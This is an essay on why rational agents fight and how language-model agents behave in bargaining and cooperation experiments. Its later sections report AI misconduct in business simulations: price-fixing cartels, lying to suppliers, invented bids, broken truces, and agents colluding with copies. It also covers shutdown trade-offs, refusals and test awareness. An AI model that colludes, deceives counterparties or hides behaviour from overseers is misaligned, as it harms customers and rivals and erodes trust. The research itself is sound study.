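Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Both prefer peace to a face-to-face gunfight, but with no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Expecting to meet again does not help, because grim trigger, which supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, works only if the victim survives to retaliate. An attacker might still hold back if it would lose something the victim provides, such as trade.

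The same problem can arise whenever striking first improves a side's chance of winning. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 70 − 15 = 55. B expects 50 − 15 = 35 from striking first, so it will keep the peace only if A gets no more than 65. The range of deals both sides will keep shrinks from 30 to 10. If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, A needs at least 65 and B will let it have no more than 55, so no division can keep both from attacking. Many divisions would still leave both sides better off than war, but they would hold only if someone could enforce them.

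Powell treats a first-strike advantage as another case of shifting power, because a side that bargains instead of attacking weakens itself by giving the other a chance to strike first. In his models, war destroys a fixed share *d* of whatever is at stake. If both sides care enough about the future, they are certain to fight once the shift in the chance of winning is larger than *d* / (1 − *d*). The shift may come from growing strength or from the difference between striking first and being struck. A shift of about 11 percentage points is enough when war destroys a tenth of the value, but no shift is large enough when war destroys half.

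Fearon doubts that first-strike advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 strongly believed that attacking first was an advantage, yet their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantage more often makes other problems worse, because it narrows the range of workable deals and so leaves less room for misjudgement.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how language models behave in a game much like the gunslingers' problem. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The agents ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and did not know how long the game would last. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 80 games in all, and 65% ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. Many agents explained their attacks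 as a precaution in case the other struck first. With three agents, 81% of games ended in an attack.

When the agents could send each other non-binding messages, the share fell to 42.5%. This is consistent with Fearon's result about costless announcements, which concerns a side that wants a better deal and so has a reason to exaggerate its toughness. Agents that would hold back if they trusted each other are in something closer to a stag hunt, where reassurance can work. Chupilkin gave the agents a ranking of outcomes without numerical payoffs, so nobody can calculate whether attacking was the rational choice. The models also differed widely in how often they attacked under the same rules, which suggests that something besides incentives influenced them.

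### Indivisible prizes

Some prizes seem impossible to share. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and two princes could hardly have shared the throne. If A and B want something that only one of them can have, no possible split lies between 45 and 75.

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize can cause war but thinks it rarely does, because a side that gives way can usually receive money or a concession on another issue in return. Powell argues that an indivisible prize never explains war by itself. A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 45 and 25 from war, because it gives each side the same chance of winning as war would, without the losses from fighting. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction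 contracts.

The loser of the draw gets nothing, but can still expect 45 by fighting if it is A, or 25 if it is B. Whoever loses therefore has a reason to ignore the result, and both know this before they draw. Again, neither side can make a binding promise to accept it. Clifton lists separately the case where agents have no way to hold a lottery at all, which seems less likely for AI systems than for medieval kings.

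### Incompatible demands

Rational agents can fight even if they know each other's strength and can make binding promises. In Clifton's account, this happens when each agent commits to a demand before it knows what the other will demand, and the two demands are incompatible.

Suppose A must commit to demanding either 70 or 50 of a prize worth 100, while B must commit to demanding either 50 or 30. If both make the lower demand, 20 is left over and they split it equally. If both make the higher demand, their demands total 120 and they go to war.

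| | B demands 30 | B demands 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 50** | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| **A demands 70** | 70, 30 | 45, 25 |

The game has the same structure as chicken. By demanding 70 instead of 50, A gains 10 if B makes the lower demand and loses 5 if B makes the higher one. A should therefore demand 70 if it thinks the chance that B will demand 30 is more than one in three. B faces the same gains and losses, so it should demand 50 instead of 30 if it thinks the chance that A will demand 50 is more than one in three. If each thinks the other is equally likely to make either demand, both make the higher demand and they fight. Each makes the best choice given its beliefs, but underestimates how likely the other is to make the higher demand.

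An obvious remedy is to wait and see what the other side demands. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) studies AI systems that can bind themselves to a bargaining procedure, called a program, that takes the other side's program into account. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. The model excludes private information and broken promises, so any remaining conflict must have another cause.

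In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni explains why waiting can put even such systems at a disadvantage. If B looks at A's program before choosing its own, it is probably willing to adapt to what it finds. A can exploit this by adding a rule to its program that demands more from anyone who looked first. Looking then makes war less likely but probably gets B a worse deal, so B may commit without looking if it is willing to risk war for a better one. Both agents may reason this way and commit to demands that clash.

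B could instead use a program that lowers its demand whenever the two sides' demands are incompatible. But A could add a rule that demands more from such programs, so B faces the same choice. The agents also can't count on thinking alike, because they might follow the same general theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they consider important. DiGiovanni argues only that rationality and the power to make binding commitments do not guarantee that agents will avoid conflict.

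The ability to make binding commitments can even make conflict more likely, because an agent that can't bind itself may still back down when demands clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, warns that several parties could commit to incompatible demands.

### Conflict-prone preferences

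The examples so far assume that each side cares only about its own expected share and losses. Clifton also considers agents that are less averse to conflict. In the extreme case, an agent might want only to harm the other, and then no deal could make both better off. Clifton thinks such agents are unlikely. Milder cases matter more because they shrink the bargaining range, which makes it easier for the uncertainty, shifts in power and wrong guesses already described to prevent a deal.

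Spite means valuing another's loss for its own sake. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to themselves. If A gets 55 of the prize and B gets 45, A values peace at 55 − 22.5 = 32.5. War gives A an expected 45 and B an expected 25, so A values it at 45 − 12.5, which is also 32.5. A therefore needs more than 55 to prefer peace, up from 45 without spite. Likewise, B needs more than 35, up from 25. The range of A's shares for which both prefer peace shrinks from 30 wide to 10, between 55 and 65. If each cared about the other's loss as much as its own gain, the range would disappear.

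If only A is spiteful, the range runs from 55 to 75, so A's spite also helps it by ruling out the deals that are best for B. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* notes that removing spite from AI systems may have a drawback, because rivals may offer worse deals to systems they see as less spiteful. The paper says the effect will probably be fairly small, partly because rivals may know little about what shaped a system's preferences.

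Some language models make choices that look spiteful. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to divide points between themselves and a rival model. In one game, a model could take 5 points and give its rival 7, or take 4 and give its rival 2. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini chose the second option, explaining that the first would leave it behind. This lowered its own score by 1 point and its rival's by 5, which would make sense for an agent that values each point its rival loses at a fifth of a point or more. In the bargaining example, spite of one fifth on both sides would cut the range from 30 to 20. A Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave up 4 points to lower its rival's score after seeing the rival make an aggressive choice.

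But the choices are hard to interpret. A model from the French company Mistral also took the 4 points but justified this as fair, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues class it as consistently cooperative. The instructions presented the game as an evaluation, so a model may have been trying to beat its rival, as a chess player would, without valuing harm for its own sake.

An unforgiving agent would rather keep punishing the other side indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. If an unforgiving A insists on 70 and an unforgiving B insists on 50, they act like agents with incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. They would keep punishing each other even if each knew the truth about the other.

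A taste for risk has a similar effect. Suppose that A and B strongly prefer a chance of everything to a certain share, so that a share of *x* is worth only *x*² / 100 to them. Half of the prize is then worth 25 to each. Each still loses 15 by fighting. War is worth 45 to A, as before, but A now needs a share of about 67 to do as well in peace. B needs a share of 50. Since they need about 117 between them, no division of the prize will satisfy both. Fearon thinks few leaders have had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. Powell points out that even these agents would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser would again have a reason to break the agreement.

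Clifton suggests two ways AI systems could acquire conflict-prone preferences. Developers might select them for beating opponents, in which case an agent can do well by harming others, or the systems might mistake biased human behaviour for a reliable guide to what people want.

### How complete the list is

Clifton claims that the list covers every costly conflict between rational agents, apart from a few implausible cases. The argument starts from a theorem about games in which all players know one another's payoffs. If the players can make commitments that depend on others' commitments, and can settle matters by a shared lottery, they can reach, in equilibrium, any outcome that wastes nothing and gives each of them more than it could secure alone. So if every equilibrium involves waste, the players must lack a way to commit, a way to hold a lottery, or information about one another.

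Even if an equilibrium without waste exists, the players may not reach it. They may settle on a worse one, like two hunters who both hunt hare because each expects the other to. Or they may guess wrongly about each other, as agents do when they make incompatible demands. Clifton adds one far-fetched possibility, in which an agent refuses to cooperate because it suspects that the other punishes cooperators.

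Theorists who make different assumptions list fewer causes of conflict. Fearon assumes that states will find a good equilibrium if there is one, so he does not list miscoordination as a cause. Powell reduces Fearon's three causes to two, private information and commitment problems. He accepts that states could get stuck in a bad equilibrium, but he considers this a weak explanation unless someone can say why they would end up there. DiGiovanni replies that nobody should assume AI systems will reach any equilibrium, since they may have reasons to commit before they know enough about each other.

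Clifton's list seems to omit at least one cause. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes that even extremely capable agents might start from different prior beliefs. If so, A and B could share all their evidence and still disagree about who would win. If A put its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B put its own at 0.8, they would fight even though neither had hidden anything, broken a promise or misjudged the other's demands. Fearon excludes this case by assuming that rational parties with the same information reach the same beliefs. Goldstein's point that people and AI systems may analyse information differently gives some reason to doubt that assumption here.

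The list also treats each side as a single agent. Powell describes a government that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it makes peace. It may choose war even though its country as a whole would do better with a deal, because its rivals at home can't credibly promise to share the gains from peace. People who direct an AI agent could likewise benefit from a dispute while others in their organisation bear the losses. The list also covers only rational agents, so it leaves out those that fight out of habit or by mistake.

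Even a complete list of causes would not predict when agents will fight. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining any particular war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example with a weak or tough B, if anyone could tell from public facts that B was tough, A could tell too, and it would offer 35 and avoid the war. War therefore happens only when A had no way to foresee it.

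An observer who knew how sure A was that B was weak could still predict how often such wars would happen. If A correctly put the chance at 80%, it would fight in a fifth of cases. If it put the chance at 60%, it would offer 35 and never fight. The frequency of the other kinds of conflict also depends on how fast power shifts, how much a first strike helps and what each side expects the other to demand. Clifton's list contains no estimates of these quantities for AI systems.

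## The case that training, not calculation, sets how agents behave

A third explanation is that training leaves a language model with habits, such as helping other agents or driving a hard bargain, and that the wording of a task, more than the payoffs, determines which habit takes over. Developers first train the model to predict a huge amount of text, most of it written by people, and then reward it for completing tasks and behaving as an assistant should. The previous two explanations assume that an agent compares the payoffs of its options and picks the best one, but a language model may never make that comparison.

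If this is right, two models can behave differently under identical incentives, and rewording a model's instructions can change its behavior even when every payoff stays the same. In Chupilkin's simulated standoffs, some models attacked far more often than others under the same rules, which hints at the first effect.

### Different models under the same incentives

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had nine freely downloadable models play a prisoner's dilemma that human volunteers had played in an earlier experiment. In the first comparison, 625 agents occupied a grid, and each round an agent made one move against all its neighbours, usually four. It earned 7 from a neighbour if both cooperated and 10 if it defected against a cooperator. It earned nothing from a neighbour that defected, whichever move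 it made, so agents had a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear. The instructions used colours as names for the two moves to make the game harder to recognise.

The models cooperated at markedly different rates, even though everything else stayed the same. Alibaba's Qwen3 cooperated most. Versions of Meta's Llama models with part of their safety training undone also behaved differently from the originals. This is more direct evidence that training affects behavior, because the altered models were made from the originals.

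A newer model, Llama 4, came closest to the human results. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and the Llama 4 agents in 29%, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But individual cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. People's willingness to cooperate also changed steadily with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, while the agents often reacted more sharply. After a defection on the grid, the agents responded in the opposite direction from people.

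The researchers had picked Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one, so the similar averages are weak evidence of a deeper similarity. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random made the results more human in some respects, but did not correct the rules the other agents followed. The models are also older than the ones companies now use as agents. Still, the experiment shows that we can infer little about why a group's members cooperate from how much the group cooperates overall.

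### Instrumental and terminal reasons for helping

An agent may help another for instrumental reasons, because helping serves its own goals, for example by earning a favour in return. It may also have a terminal reason, which is that it values the other's success for its own sake. Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that the same helpful act can come from either kind of reason, but that the two lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself only because copies share its goals should stop when someone gives the copy opposing goals, whereas an agent that values the copy's success for its own sake should continue.

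In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates only to protect its future payoffs will defect once it learns that the current round is the last. Suppose instead that agent A values each point its partner B gets as much as *w* points of its own. If B cooperates, A values cooperating at 3 + 3*w* and defecting at 5, so it cooperates when *w* is above 2/3. If B defects, A values cooperating at 5*w* and defecting at 1 + *w*, so it cooperates when *w* is above 1/4. An agent with *w* above 2/3 therefore cooperates even in a single secret round with a partner it knows will defect.

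Such an agent is easy to exploit. It may also be hard to stop from colluding, because it would still have a reason to help its partner even if the two were kept from meeting again.

### An experiment with upkeep costs

Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of reason. They told each model that its platform charged every model 10 credits per round for computing and permanently shut down any model whose balance fell below zero. Models earned credits by doing tasks. In each test, the model chose between two packages of work, one better for itself and one better for another model.

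| What was at stake | Package better for the model | Package better for the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Credits** | 10, 40 or 160 credits for itself at first, then adjusted amounts | 40 credits for the other |
| **The model's survival** | 1 credit for itself, just enough to survive | 10,000 credits for the other |
| **The other's survival** | 100 credits for itself | 1 credit for the other, just enough to survive |
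| **Kinds of task** | More of the tasks the model prefers | More of those tasks for the other |

The last choice was included because credits can be useful later, whereas a preferred task is harder to exchange for anything else. Giving away a preferred task is therefore better evidence of a terminal reason than giving away credits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, would give up some credits to label data instead of writing tutorials.

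Perrault and Wilder also varied how they described the other model. In some cases, they called it a "continuation" or a "fork" of the first model, with the same weights (the numbers set by training) and the same text in view. In other cases, they called it a copy with a different history or a different model altogether. In some tests, they added that the different model had similar goals, had similar capabilities or spent its spare resources on video games.

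Each combination came in three settings. In the baseline, the choice would stay hidden from the other model. In the public setting, future partners could see it. In the repeated evaluation, the instructions described a training simulation that scored each model on the average number of credits it collected over many runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as much as one for itself. It valued credits for other models less. It would accept shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, but would almost never do so for any other model, including its fork. It would also let its continuation be shut down in return for 100 credits, as if it cared only about the sum of the two balances. When its choices became public, it gave other models more credits and more of its preferred tasks, which suggests that it cared about its reputation. Its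 choices about shutdown did not become more generous.

Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol acts out of terminal concern for models presented as very close to itself, and mostly for instrumental reasons towards others. Their strongest evidence is the contrast between "fork" and "continuation", because the two descriptions differed by one word and the model could gain the same under either. But the result could also mean that the model treats a continuation as its own future self, in which case giving it 10,000 credits is hardly a sacrifice. Perrault and Wilder note that AI agents may not draw a sharp line between themselves and others.

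GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also showed mixed reasons. It gave some weight to keeping every kind of partner running, about as much when its choices were public as when they were private. But when they were public, it gave models unlike itself more credits and preferred tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was far more generous. In the baseline, it valued credits for nearly all other models as much as its own, gave up its preferred mix of tasks and let itself be shut down to keep others running. It was less protective of the model that played video games. Making its choices public changed little, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to something other than self-interest. When choices were public and the other model was its own continuation, Fable refused 43 of 48 requests to choose whether to let itself be shut down, so that result is much less certain than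 the rest.

The repeated evaluation gave models a reason to help their own copies. Suppose every copy can take 10 credits for itself or give 40 to another copy. If they all give, they average 40 credits each instead of the 10 they would get by taking. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative overall and mostly tried to collect credits for themselves immediately. Fable 5.1 responded most strategically once the instructions mentioned a score, although its generosity had looked most like a habit. It began to favour its own continuation and fork over other models, which is closer to what a calculating agent would do.

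A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to these motives. GLM 5.3 often mentioned reputation when publicity made it more generous. But when it assigned different tasks to the model that played video games, it didn't clearly give the game-playing as its reason. The available summaries of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning left out some changes in its behaviour almost entirely.

The models may also have been guessing what the researchers wanted. Even in the baseline, 19% of GLM 5.3's sampled responses mentioned that the situation might be a test or otherwise artificial. Perrault and Wilder warn that reframing a task can dramatically change what current models do, so their results may not predict behaviour elsewhere. This sensitivity to framing makes the findings a poor guide to how generous each model will be at work, but it supports the idea that wording strongly influences behaviour.

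### Copies that act alike

Many agents may have the same habits because companies run many copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when copies of Claude started work together. In a programming project, 18 of 30 agents named their own line of work "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

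In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always act alike get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, but neither can exploit the other. If agent A thinks its copy will match its move with probability *r*, it expects 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from defecting, so cooperating looks better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should reason this way, because A's move doesn't cause its copy's move, and the standard argument for defection counts only what A's move causes. In any case, Anthropic's agents got the worse of the two matching outcomes, so similarity alone did not make them cooperate.

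Similarity hurts agents more when they need to act differently from each other. In the game of chicken, copies that always make the same move either both swerve or both crash. In an experiment much like the shared-service problem, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests but got only 117 jobs accepted.

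Acting alike can also help agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One had written in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

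Shared habits could explain this, but so could calculation, because high prices, like cooperation, can be an equilibrium among sellers that meet repeatedly. The experiment shows that blocking private messages may not prevent collusion, but it doesn't show why the agents colluded. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and won't all be copies of Claude.

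### What different kinds of training may teach

Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that each way of training agents to deal with other agents could create its own problem. Developers already train models as subagents, which carry out work that another agent assigns. A subagent earns reward by doing what the other agent asks, so it may learn to defer to agents in general.

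In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that should have worked alone helped one another, some even though it set back their own task. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part in this behavior. Perrault and Wilder caution that the public evidence fits several explanations. The agents may have valued the group's success for its own sake, expected the success of similar agents to serve their own preferences, or found coordination easy because they were nearly identical.

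A developer might also reward each agent according to how much it contributes compared with the rest of its group. Anderson expects this to encourage agents to let others do the work, claim too much credit and hide their methods so that others can't copy them.

In an extreme case, training on the prisoner's dilemma might reward A for its own points minus B's. A would then get 0 when both cooperate or both defect, 5 when it defects against a cooperator, and −5 when it cooperates with a defector. This gives A no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even though the people it works for would get 3 points from the first and only 1 from the second. An agent that kept trying to outscore others after training would act as if it were spiteful, although nobody intended that.

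Anderson's predictions about relative reward are largely untested because the public record so far describes only subagent training and some training for business. Competitive business tasks could teach agents to exploit or threaten rivals. Training an agent to resist exploitation could also make it too persistent in pursuing its goal. Such an agent may treat others as obstacles, as copies of Claude did when Anthropic gave them incompatible tasks. Adding a second model to penalise bad behaviour may not help if that behaviour still earns reward, since the agent could learn to hide it.

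### Claude in the vending business

The company Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models compete. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in the Arena, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its price when a rival ran out of stock, which is ordinary business, but also colluded with another rival to fix the price of bottled water.

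Its successor, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, says the company removed this training after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Opus 4.8 no longer misbehaved in the same way in Vending-Bench, but it was easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At a lower effort setting, the figures were $5,787 and $7,971.

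Anderson slightly overstates the change in writing that the bad behaviour disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or power-seeking of the kind seen in earlier models, but the new model still joined price cartels, though less often. The comparison is also not a controlled experiment, because two versions of a model can differ in many ways. Even so, Anthropic knew which training it had removed and had already linked that training to dishonesty, so the comparison is better evidence than a difference between two companies' models.

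The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price collusion. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8.

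TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 truces with competitors, while a GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. Claude Opus 5 also set a record for the benchmark, paid almost no refunds and invented bids from suppliers.

Fable 5's conduct is hard to reconcile with the generosity of Fable 5.1, the version Perrault and Wilder tested, which would let itself be shut down to keep an unfamiliar model running. Changes between the versions may explain part of the difference. But the tasks also differed. Fable 5 was asked to make as much money as possible, while Fable 5.1 was told that there was no correct answer. A model that has learned both to be considerate and to compete hard could do either, depending on the kind of situation it seems to be in.

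### Incentives that act through training

Those who think incentives matter most can reply that reward shapes the habits themselves. Suppose a developer trains an agent on thousands of prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.9, against partners that follow grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates can expect 30 points per game, while one that defects from the start can expect 14, so training strengthens cooperation. If the developer then deploys the agent in a market where it meets each partner only once, it may keep cooperating even though defection would now earn more. It learned to cooperate because cooperation earned more in training, though anyone who studied only the market would conclude that it ignores incentives. Further training in the market could teach it to defect.

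Incentives can also act on the developer, as Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.8 shows. The model was more honest but made less money, and Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills without bringing back the misbehaviour. Customers who want agents that bargain well give developers a reason to train them to do so. Andon Labs says models will misbehave if their training rewards it.

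However, reward does not determine exactly which habits an agent learns, so knowing that a developer rewarded profit is not enough to predict them. Anthropic wanted a model that was good at business and hard to cheat, and dishonesty was a side effect. Dishonesty was not necessary for success, since GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and paying refunds, although it too joined price cartels.

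Perrault and Wilder expect habits to become more durable, because companies will want agents that behave consistently while working for long periods and dealing with others who have different goals. Changing the payoffs after such agents are in use might then have less immediate effect. For example, if the operator of a shared service began to fine heavy users, the agents might keep sending as many requests as before until their developers retrained them with the fine in place.

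## Whether agents change their behaviour when incentives change

Changing the payoffs should change the behaviour of agents that calculate, but often not that of agents that follow habits from training. Two studies from 2026 tested this on language models. In one, most models contributed the same amount to prevent a disaster whether it was certain, unlikely or impossible. In the other, models that almost always defected in a single game cooperated much more when repetition, mediators or contracts gave them a reason to. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies gave the models different instructions as well as different games.

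### A shared risk of losing everything

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game originally designed to study how people deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player put in. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery decides whether they all lose everything, which happens with probability *p*, or all keep what they have left.

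Reaching the target takes 120 of the group's 240 units, so an equal split leaves each player with 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*. Contributing is therefore better for the group on average when

20 > 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/2.

Any total other than zero or 120 units wastes money, because units above 120 achieve nothing and a pool that falls short protects nobody. At a 10% risk of loss, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if the group contributes exactly 120. At a 90% risk, they keep an average of only 4 if nobody contributes.

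Even at high risk, a player should pay only if it expects the others to pay too. One player can add at most 40 units, so it does best to keep its money if nobody else contributes. Nobody paying is therefore an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty. When the risk is at least 1/2, an equal split is also an equilibrium, which makes the game resemble a stag hunt.

Paying into the pool cannot help the player or anyone else when the risk is zero, or when the pool is already full or can no longer be filled. Neither caution nor concern for the group can justify paying in these situations, so they are the clearest test of whether a model responds to what is at stake.

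Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models of a kind companies might deploy in large numbers. In the basic experiment, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk. The table gives the average number of units each agent paid at three of those levels, first with the original instructions and then with instructions saying that only the agent's own payoff mattered.

| | Original, no risk | Original, 10% | Original, 90% | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% | Own payoff, 90% |
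|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

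With the original instructions, every model except Grok paid close to an equal share at every positive risk, and its payments hardly changed as the risk rose. Grok paid much more, but its payments did not rise steadily with the risk. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%. Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk at all. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing in that case, but it paid about the same at a 10% risk as at a 90% risk.

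The models' success rates were a poor guide to how they played. Gemini and Grok both reached the target in every game, but Gemini's agents ended with an average of 20 units and Grok's with only 5. Grok's groups usually reached the target by about the seventh round and then kept paying. Qwen3 paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the last, so its groups reached the target in only 2 of 110 games. All 110 would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its ninth-round move in the last round. Qwen3 skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have been reacting to the round number rather than the amount in the pool.

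The original instructions called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach the target and mentioned an average of 2 units per player per round, but they didn't specify what each player should aim for. Removing the hints about an equal split did not reduce any model's contributions, and most of the contributions at zero risk remained under neutral wording. But when an opening paragraph said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing at zero risk and Qwen3 contributed far less than before, though Grok hardly changed.

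Stating the goal had less effect on how much the models took the size of the risk into account. Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. Qwen3 contributed somewhat more as the risk rose but never enough to reach the target, so its contributions had no benefit.

A strong dislike of risk could explain some of this. A very cautious player might prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40, even though the gamble is worth 36 on average. That would fit Claude and Gemini once they knew their goal, since both then treated no risk differently from some risk. But risk aversion can't explain payments at zero risk, and it doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour well. When Huynh and colleagues added the goal to the neutral wording, Luna's payments at a risk of 10% fell from about 19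 to 8, though a fixed attitude to risk should not depend on whether the goal is stated.

### Partners that follow a fixed rule

When copies of one model play together, an agent that adapts to its partners can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule. Huynh and colleagues therefore put single agents in games with five scripted players. In some games, the scripted players always paid 0, so the pool could never reach 120. In others, they always paid 4 and filled the pool without the agent's help. The agent's best choice in both cases was to pay nothing. When the scripted players always paid 2, or copied the group's average, the agent did best by paying a total of 0 if the risk was below 1/2 and 20 if it was above 1/2.

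Across 1,000 such games, no model kept all its money. The models played optimally in 186 games, and in all of those the best total was an equal share of 20, which most models tended to pay anyway. For every model but Grok, the kind of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in payments, while risk, alone or combined with the kind of partner, accounted for at most 5%. For an agent that always chose the best reply, risk would have accounted for half of the variation.

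An agent doesn't know at first that its partners follow a script, so it may have good reason to pay in the early rounds while it learns about them. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is settled. GPT-5.6 Luna made no payments after that point, and Claude and Gemini made very few. Qwen3 wasted an average of about 10 units per game on such payments, and Grok about 14. Some of this may have been due to bad arithmetic, because the instructions listed every past payment but not the running total. Qwen3 also paid more when its partners paid nothing (30 units) than when they paid their share (18 units).

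Fixed habits can make a group fail when different models play together. Six Gemini agents always reached the target in the tests, but with no margin. When a Qwen3 agent replaced one of them, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. It usually failed because Qwen3 skipped its last payment. Groups of five Claude or five Grok agents paid enough extra to cover Qwen3's shortfall.

### Which model selection would favour

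Incentives can also change which agents remain in use, even if no agent changes its own behaviour. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate what would happen if agents that earned less tended to switch to the models of agents that earned more. They did not run the process itself.

In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3 at low, medium and high risk. Group members share the same pool and face the same lottery, so whoever contributes least always does at least as well as the rest. But at a risk of 90%, the populations that selection produced would reach the target only 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

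In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at risks of 50% and 90%. The payoffs at 90% show why. When one Qwen3 agent joins five Gemini agents, the group often misses the target, so the Qwen3 agent expects about 9.5 units and each Gemini agent expects about 9.2. This small lead helps Qwen3 spread in a population of six, but in a population of 30, most Gemini agents are in groups without the Qwen3 agent and get 20 units each. A Gemini agent there expects about 18.1 units on average, nearly twice as much as the Qwen3 agent.

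The winner changed from Qwen3 to Gemini with as few as seven or eight agents. At a risk of 10%, agents lose little by missing the target, and Qwen3 won in both populations. These results depend on which models compete and how strongly agents favour higher earners. When this preference was weak, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna did best in the population of six at the two higher risks.

### Adding repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

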